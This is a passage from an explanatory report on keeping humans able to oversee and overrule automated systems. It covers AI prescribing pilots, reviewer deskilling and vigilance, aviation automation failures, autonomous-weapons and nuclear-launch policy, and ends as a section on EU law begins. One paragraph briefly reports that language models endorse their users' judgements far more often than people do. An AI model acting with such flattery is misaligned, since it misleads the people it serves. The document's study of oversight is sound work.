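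Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4% in the second stage, about 20 of 500 patients would have prescriptions that the reviewing physician would not have written. Those disagreements could be minor, such as two doctors preferring different creams that work equally well, or serious, such as the AI missing that a patient was pregnant, when some acne treatments are unsuitable. The figure also doesn't show who was right, and a physician who sees the AI's choice first may agree too easily. Before each step, some physicians should choose a treatment without seeing the AI's answer, and someone else should assess the disagreements by how much harm they could do.

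The record also needs enough difficult cases. If one patient in 100 is pregnant, there is about a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will be. Testers can fill this gap with invented patients before real ones depend on the result. Acne treatments also take weeks to work, so if 100 people signed up in the first few days, the pilot could reach its second stage before anyone knew whether the first patients had got better.

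For agents in general, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose "justified delegation", which means widening what a system may do only where evidence shows that people can detect its failures, recover from them safely and keep its authority within limits. They warn against treating ability as a substitute for this evidence. One popular measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Completing eight-hour tasks half the time is impressive, but it doesn't show that people can leave the agent unsupervised for eight hours.

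An institution should also set these conditions before it sees the results, and someone other than the supplier should decide whether the system has met them. Otherwise each success becomes a reason to extend the system to an untried use. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approval of one medical use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than people had planned. Utah has already allowed another company to renew some psychiatric medicines.

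### What should trigger a step back

The state should need much less evidence to restore human approval of prescriptions than to reduce it. If it pauses a safe system for a week, some patients wait for a cream or see a doctor, but if it waits for proof that a faulty system is dangerous, patients may be injured in the meantime. One serious injury that the system might have caused should be enough to restore human approval of every prescription during the investigation.

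For smaller errors, an alarm can be based on the daily sample. In the agency with 100 checks a day and an expected error rate of 1%, five or more errors in a day would be a reasonable trigger. Chance alone would set it off about once in 290 days. If the error rate suddenly rose to 5%, the alarm would go off on about 56% of days, so the agency would probably learn of the rise within two days. A slower rise would need a second alarm based on several weeks of results.

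Some triggers do not require any errors. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose withholding, reducing or suspending a medical system's authority when the conditions that supported it fail. A new version of the model, a new drug or a new group of patients would each count as such a failure, because the old record no longer describes what the system does. So would a backlog of unread reviews, or physicians who miss errors that a tester has planted, because the prescriptions may be as good as before but nobody would find out if they weren't.

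It must also be clear who can order the retreat. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla requires all parties, including the company, to approve changes to the safety protocol in writing and sign them. That is a sensible way to prevent the protocol from being quietly loosened, but an emergency retreat should not have to wait for the company's signature.

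Finally, going back to case-by-case approval requires enough people to review the cases. The agency with ten reviewers can properly examine 600 of its 5,000 daily decisions. If it restores full review and keeps accepting 5,000 cases, the queue will grow by 4,400 a day, and within a week managers will be pressing reviewers to work faster. The agency therefore has to decide in advance which cases it would stop taking, which could wait and which would go to borrowed staff, who must still be able to do the work unaided.

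## How can the ability to overrule be kept from decaying?

An agency can fall back on human review only if its reviewers can still do the work, and a machine that rarely fails gives them little practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories, power plants and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. She also has to take over when the plant is behaving unusually, which takes more skill than normal operation. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to step in during an emergency has no time to do this.

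A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". That description fits a reviewer who has only the machine's information, but it is too strong where the reviewer has information the machine lacks, as the bail judge in Dane County did. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

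### Attention during a long shift

In the Second World War, radar operators began missing aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. The psychologist Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Bainbridge concluded from such results that nobody can watch for rare events for much longer than half an hour.

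Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of over a million women in England. The experts found cancers at the same rate even after reading 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. They also read faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of women they called back for tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

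These experts set their own pace and had to make a decision about every woman. A reviewer with a stack of files is in a similar position if she opens them. The safety driver in a self-driving car is more like Mackworth's observers, because she mostly waits for something to happen.

### Errors that are missed because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They may stop searching sooner, or want stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to wandering attention.

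When a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, its errors are a rare target for the person reviewing its work. If the same figures applied to her, she would catch 93% of the errors when the machine was wrong half the time, but only 70% when it was wrong 1% of the time. The size of the effect may differ for written summaries, because checking one is different from searching an image. Expertise does not remove the problem, since trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

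### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 doctors, with nearly 28 years of experience on average, performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

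Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months; they may only have changed their habits.

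With AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that AI could not make up the loss. But heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI after its introduction.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that this fall was not statistically significant, a common objection to the claim that skill was lost. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the average fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay the same.

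Later studies have not found deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

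Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse only because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect could disappear once the AI is gone. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less likely. It measured unaided detection over three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms, and found no decline. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide some loss of skill. Replying to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), which has the same title as the Polish study, the Polish researchers said their work was meant to generate hypotheses. The three studies leave deskilling among experienced doctors possible but unproven.

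Beginners face a different risk, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling", in which they fail to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people solved 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant and then three more without it. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three, against 77% for the others. Assistant users who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is only suggestive. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so the lower scores of assistant users probably reflect missed practice more than lost ability. But missed practice is what causes never-skilling,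 and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a similar result for programmers learning an unfamiliar software library.

### When agreeing is free

A reviewer who spots an error may still let it through if objecting would cause her more trouble than agreeing. Allan Tucker, another professor who commented on the Polish study, points out that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision, so agreeing may feel safer. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings, only disagreement with the software would lead to an investigation.

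Suppose a reviewer thinks the machine is wrong with probability *q*. Wrongly overriding it would cost her *b* in blame and paperwork, and wrongly approving its answer would cost her *a*. If she looks only to her own interests, she overrides when *qa* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*, which means when

*q* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly accepting its answer are equally bad for her, she overrides whenever she thinks the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override is four times as bad for her, she overrides only when she is more than 80% sure the machine is wrong, so she would sign an answer that she believed had a 75% chance of being wrong.

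Few studies have directly measured how many errors this pressure lets through. The closest evidence comes from the Kenyan clinics, where officers left far fewer red alerts unresolved once managers were comparing their rates. Most of those alerts were sound, but the same pressure would have done harm if the system had been unreliable.

### Planting known errors

Airports use *threat image projection* so that screeners see rare targets more often. It inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners learn straight afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Managers also use the results to decide who needs more training.

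*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real images contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images that all contained one, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the real images without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

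Other results are less favourable. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to get people to miss fewer rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

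An agency could plant errors in its AI's output in much the same way, as long as it stopped them from taking effect. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, because a police officer who practises on invented facts may get no better at noticing that a summary leaves out a threat. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted should reduce this danger, but I know of no evidence that doing so removes it.

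Planted errors are also a direct way to measure a catch rate. If a reviewer catches 28 out of 40, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/40) ≈ 0.14.

Her true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 56% to 84%. A colleague who catches 34 out of 40 looks better, but the difference could be chance. Halving the margin would take 160 planted errors, or about eight months at one per working day. An agency will learn a team's overall catch rate much sooner than any one reviewer's.

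### Why the override rate says little

Many organisations already count how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendations, which takes less work than planting errors. But the same rejection rate can arise in very different situations. The table shows two reviewers who each see 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

| | Excellent machine, attentive reviewer | Poor machine, inattentive reviewer |
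|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong ones she rejects | 9 | 10 |
| Right ones she rejects | 5 | 4 |
| Override rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Errors after review | 6 | 94 |

In general, if the machine is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer's catch rate is *c* and her false rejection rate is *f*, the override rate is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A single number is not enough to work out three unknowns. Setting a target for that number would be harmful, because a reviewer can meet any target by rejecting or approving cases at random.

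The rate is more informative when combined with planted errors. Suppose the reviewer who caught 28 of the 40 planted errors also rejects 19 real recommendations in a month, and an independent check confirms that 14 of those were wrong. If she catches 70% of real errors too, there were about 20, so she missed about six. Given the margin of error on her catch rate, she missed between about 3 and 11. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, she missed more.

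### Practising without the machine

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Operators can learn on a simulator to handle rare events and reason about faults, but it cannot include faults that nobody has thought of.

Doctors and policy writers now make similar proposals for AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work or simulation with the AI off, and to audit performance with and without it separately. They think some loss of skill is harmless, because a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths can pay more attention to examining the whole bowel. This is reasonable for a skill that nobody will need again, but a doctor who has to notice when the AI misses a growth still needs to be able to spot one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* goes further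 and proposes making practice without the system a requirement for institutions, as it is for pilots.

The colonoscopy studies do not show that such practice works. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of colonoscopies without it. If those doctors lost skill, frequent work without AI was not enough to prevent it. No study described here compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who did not.

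Turning the AI off may also mean worse care for patients. Using old cases with known answers avoids this. A radiologist could read 20 old scans a month without AI, which would give her practice and show the hospital how well she does unaided. It seems sensible to require trainees to attempt cases alone before they get access to the tool.

### Rest, rotation and time

Some rules require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against such limits for breast screening, because readers raised more false alarms after a break. They also describe an airport study in which screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many projected threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Reviewers who work through cases at their own pace should therefore probably choose their own breaks. Fixed breaks make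 more sense for people who monitor a process and cannot control when something happens.

Rotating between tasks could combine rest with practice. For example, a benefits officer could review the machine's decisions in the morning and decide cases herself in the afternoon. These studies of breaks did not test this arrangement.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case, which Gaube and colleagues list as an organisational condition of oversight. But extra time does not guarantee that people use it well. In laboratory searches, people still tended to miss rare targets even when they were forced to wait before answering or shown which parts of the image they had not looked at. Protected time is necessary for a reviewer who would otherwise have 43 seconds per decision, but managers should still measure what she catches.

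### Making it safe to disagree

The simplest way to protect reviewers who override is to make approving as demanding as overriding. An agency could ask for a short reason for every override and for a random sample of approvals. When an override turns out badly, the agency could judge the reviewer on what she knew at the time. The case for these measures rests on reviewers' incentives, and no good trial shows how many more errors reviewers would catch.

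Feedback has a firmer basis. Bainbridge argues that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and learning whether they were right. But if an agency investigates only overrides, a reviewer will hear about the right recommendations she rejected and not the wrong ones she approved, so she will learn to object less. The agency should also check some of her approvals and tell her about the errors she missed.

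For some decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, the right answer never becomes clear. The best feedback available is then a second opinion from someone who has seen neither the AI's answer nor the human's, although that opinion may be wrong too.

### Colleagues or a better screen?

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than the usual focus on a person and a machine suggests. Professionals develop much of their expertise by talking to one another, and AI may reduce these conversations. A risk score looks certain, so an official may not ask a colleague about it. A chatbot may also make people less willing to hear criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

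She also emphasises reviewers' relationships with developers and with the people affected by decisions. A caseworker who can call the developer may learn that an odd result is a known fault, and one who speaks to claimants may hear that a record is wrong. She does not test in her essay whether closer relationships help reviewers catch more errors, but she identifies a need that individual training cannot meet. A reviewer with doubts about a case needs someone to discuss them with, and a manager who will not treat the discussion as wasted time.

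The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* led to a similar conclusion about interface design. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other reviewers. An interface could help by listing doubtful answers first and showing reviewers how colleagues had handled similar ones.

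Design can also make people seem attentive when they are not. Bainbridge notes that managers often make operators keep a log so that they watch the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box that a reviewer must tick before approving may work no better. Even making people answer first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. The workshops did not test whether the proposed interfaces help people catch more errors. An agency could find out by planting the same kinds of error before and after it changes the interface.

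## Should a machine ever have the last word?

Aviation's basic rule gives the last word to a person, although in a few situations a machine has it. In the US, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation. AIN (2018), an aviation news service, reports that the rule has hardly changed since the 1930s, when flying boats with several crew members had needed someone in charge. It settled disputes between people, decades before a computer could move the controls against a pilot's wishes.

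Even among people, the authority to go ahead is weaker than the authority to stop. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) make a dispatcher on the ground responsible for cancelling a flight if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it cannot operate safely.

### Limits on the pilot and the controller

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On Airbus airliners since the A320 of 1988, a feature called *flight-envelope protection* normally stops the pilot from exceeding that angle, however hard she pulls the stick. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without fear of stalling. Boeing chose a softer limit for its 777. The controls get heavier as the pilot nears the limit, but she can still exceed it by pulling hard enough.

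The protection becomes dangerous if the computers have the angle wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions as the aircraft climbed away from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, the only one working, because it disagreed with the other two, and they pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. The crew exchanged messages with engineers on the ground, switched off part of the system to remove the protection, and landed safely. The descent had begun at 31,000 feet, so they had time to work this out.

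Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. Less than a minute before a likely collision, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were converging above Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller covering two workstations alone told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend. Both planes descended because the Russian crew followed the controller while the DHL crew followed TCAS, and they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

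The rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. Pilots still fly the plane, but they must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Crews should usually obey TCAS even if their own judgement is good, because they have to move in opposite directions. Suppose each crew independently follows it with probability *r* and otherwise does the reverse. They move apart if both obey or both disobey, which has probability

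*r*² + (1 − *r*)².

If each crew obeys 90% of the time, this is 0.82, so in 18% of encounters they would both climb or both descend.

Fighter jets have a system that takes over the controls completely. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn or are focused on a target. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with automatic ground-collision avoidance, which compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until about a second and a half before the last moment at which the jet could recover, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots until the system pulled it out of the dive.

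By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten F-16s. That figure is more convincing than most claims about accidents prevented, because a jet diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. The late trigger is also important, because pilots would switch the system off if it pulled up whenever they flew low on purpose. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

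### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the new engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single angle sensor and could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to his first officer. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

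Both crews had formal authority over the aircraft throughout. Two switches would have cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and a different crew had saved the same Lion Air plane that way the day before. But the crew of flight 610 had to identify the problem while the control column shook and other warnings indicated that their speed and altitude readings were unreliable. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

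An off switch is of little use if the pilots cannot fly the aircraft after using it. The Ethiopian crew had heard of MCAS and did use the switches, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They apparently restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### When should the machine act alone?

Five conditions separate the fighter jet's system from MCAS.

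| Condition | Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | The jet is about to hit the ground | One sensor shows a steep angle |
| Too little time for a person | A second or two remains | A pilot could usually correct a steep angle herself |
| Safe default action | Pull up, usually into empty sky | Push the nose down, perhaps near the ground |
| Reliable sensing | Known position checked against a terrain map | One sensor with nothing to check it against |
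| Usable way to switch it off | The pilot can override it from the stick | The crew must first diagnose the fault |

Airbus's protection met most of these conditions on the Lufthansa flight but not the one on sensing, and the crew survived because they had enough altitude and could turn the protection off. Boeing's redesign of MCAS addressed the same weaknesses. The software now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

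A safe default matters most, because it determines how often the machine can afford to be wrong. If failing to act in a real emergency costs *L*, acting needlessly costs *H*, and the alarm is right with probability *q*, the machine should act when

*q* > *H*/(*L* + *H*).

If a needless pull-up is a thousandth as bad as a crash, the system should pull up even if only one alarm in a thousand is real. If a needless action would kill as many people as doing nothing in a real emergency, the system should act only if more than half of its alarms are real.

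### A minute to veto a missile

Weapons rarely have a default as safe as pulling up. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew could have refused to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and almost no information to base that decision on. The Tornado's identification signal was not getting through, and the battery did not yet have the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the sky. The crew had also trained to react quickly and trust the system.

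The rarity of real missiles made the problem worse. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first month of the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

More human control would not always have led to better decisions. People who are under attack, or think they are, may misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

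### "Appropriate judgment" and "meaningful control"

The Pentagon set out US policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. The directive's main requirement, as the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) summarises it, is that designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers both autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

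The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are used, but supervised systems that defend a base or ship against very fast attacks are exempt. AGORA's summary of the policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also mentions a requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes hitting people the operators did not mean to target and causing unacceptable collateral damage.

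Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The difference is clearest for a weapon that searches for its own target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any military radar it finds in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. She has exercised judgment by choosing the target type, the area and the time. An hour later, the enemy moves a radar next to a hospital. If she cannot see this or recall the drone, she no longer has much control over what it does. Smaller areas, shorter missions and a working radio link would give her more control.

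Official wording often blurs the distinction between human judgment and human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" alongside British doctrine that refers to "meaningful human control", while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that experts at the UN talks have discussed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines both ideas and leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Patriot crew arguably exercised human judgment in 2003 but did not have much control. A rule that specified how much time and information an operator must have would be harder to satisfy with a token human than any of these phrases.

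### What governments put in writing in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered faster adoption of military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. It keeps commanders accountable and calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This definition doesn't require a person to approve an action beforehand, since a system can be corrected after it has acted.

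The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for tightening the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had moved to put part of the policy into law. Its draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A later administration would find a law harder to withdraw than a directive. But the bill does not explain what that judgment involves, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

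The June memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which the military depends. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links this to the government's dispute with Anthropic, which had questioned the reported use of its AI to plan combat operations. The government has a good argument that elected leaders, not a company, should control its weapons, but the instruction also means that an outsider with detailed knowledge of the system can no longer stop it. The civil-liberties group EPIC complains that the memorandum removes guardrails and only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

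International talks produced no binding rules. In Geneva in November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and other states blocked the proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

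The parties instead told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. This is a small advance on the group's previous mandate, which was to formulate only "a set of elements" of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the result a "significant achievement", though she also acknowledged that it might be seen less favourably.

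The United States and China committed to even less in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its own account, China did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

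Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" is also a low standard, since the Patriot crews of 2003 would have met it. The statement may still be a useful starting point for talks, but neither government could hold the other to it.

### How much speed does a military need?

Supporters of faster weapons argue that waiting for a person can get people killed. Suppose 40 drones approach a ship at 50 metres a second and its radar detects them 3 kilometres away. They will arrive in a minute, and an officer who needs five seconds to approve each shot can deal with only 12 of them. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link, which makes the drone useless if it needs permission to fire. A country that insists on approving every shot may lose to one that doesn't. Supporters add that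 AI could make attacks more precise, and the June memorandum lists reducing harm to civilians as one of its aims.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that would begin operating by October 2027 and build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. The command's mission statement is about production and cost, and does not say that weapons should choose their own targets. But a military with more drones can spare fewer people to supervise each one.

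Oliverio (2026) reports from a Washington hearing that critics worry software will find targets faster than people can check them (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This can happen even if a person fires every weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. An officer who approves a long list of buildings from such software may have little more real authority than the insurance doctors who signed rejections in batches.

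Both sides are right about different situations. When drones are approaching a ship, the enemy sets the deadline, and firing automatically at fast objects inside a small, closed area comes close to meeting the five conditions. When an army plans to bomb a building that it has watched for a week, its own commanders set the deadline and can usually allow another hour to check who is inside. Mobile missile launchers are a harder case because they may drive away within minutes, but waiting then leads to a missed opportunity more often than to the deaths of one's own crew. A military that wants to remove human approval should have to show that the enemy's speed requires it and that its sensors work in the conditions where it will use them.

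### Nuclear launch

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, and investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

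Automatic launch would fail the conditions that matter most. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch, and there is no record of real attacks on which to test the sensors. Suppose an early-warning system has a 1% chance each year of raising a convincing false alarm. If it launched missiles automatically, the chance of an accidental nuclear war within 50 years would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If officers recognised nine out of ten of these false alarms, the chance would fall to about 5%. That is still far too high, but even an imperfect reviewer can be very valuable when one error is catastrophic.

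A serious argument for some automation is that leaders who are certain their country can retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the Dead Hand, to allow retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to launch the missiles. Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) argued that faster weapons could leave a US president too little time to respond, and that an automated system might be the answer. But submarines that can survive a first strike provide much the same assurance without letting a computer start a war.

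Governments have been more willing to commit in writing to human control of nuclear weapons than of other weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. US guidance from the same autumn prohibited using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions, but the June 2026 memorandum rescinded the policy it belonged to, along with "associated guidance". The Senate's defence bill would restore a prohibition by forbidding the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but NOTUS reported that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

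Even if AI were banned from making the decision, it could still shape what the president believes. The 2022 US nuclear policy review went further than such a ban, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. A president who has ten minutes to respond and knows only what one piece of software reports would have little more than formal authority. Petrov had a second source of information, the ground radar, which showed no missiles.

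## What does the law require of the human reviewer, and does it change decisions?

Governments have written far more detailed rules about the human's role in civilian decisions than in military ones. The civilian rules take two approaches. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build systems that people can oversee, and a companion article requires the organisations that use those systems to appoint people who are able to oversee them.

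### Decisions by machine alone

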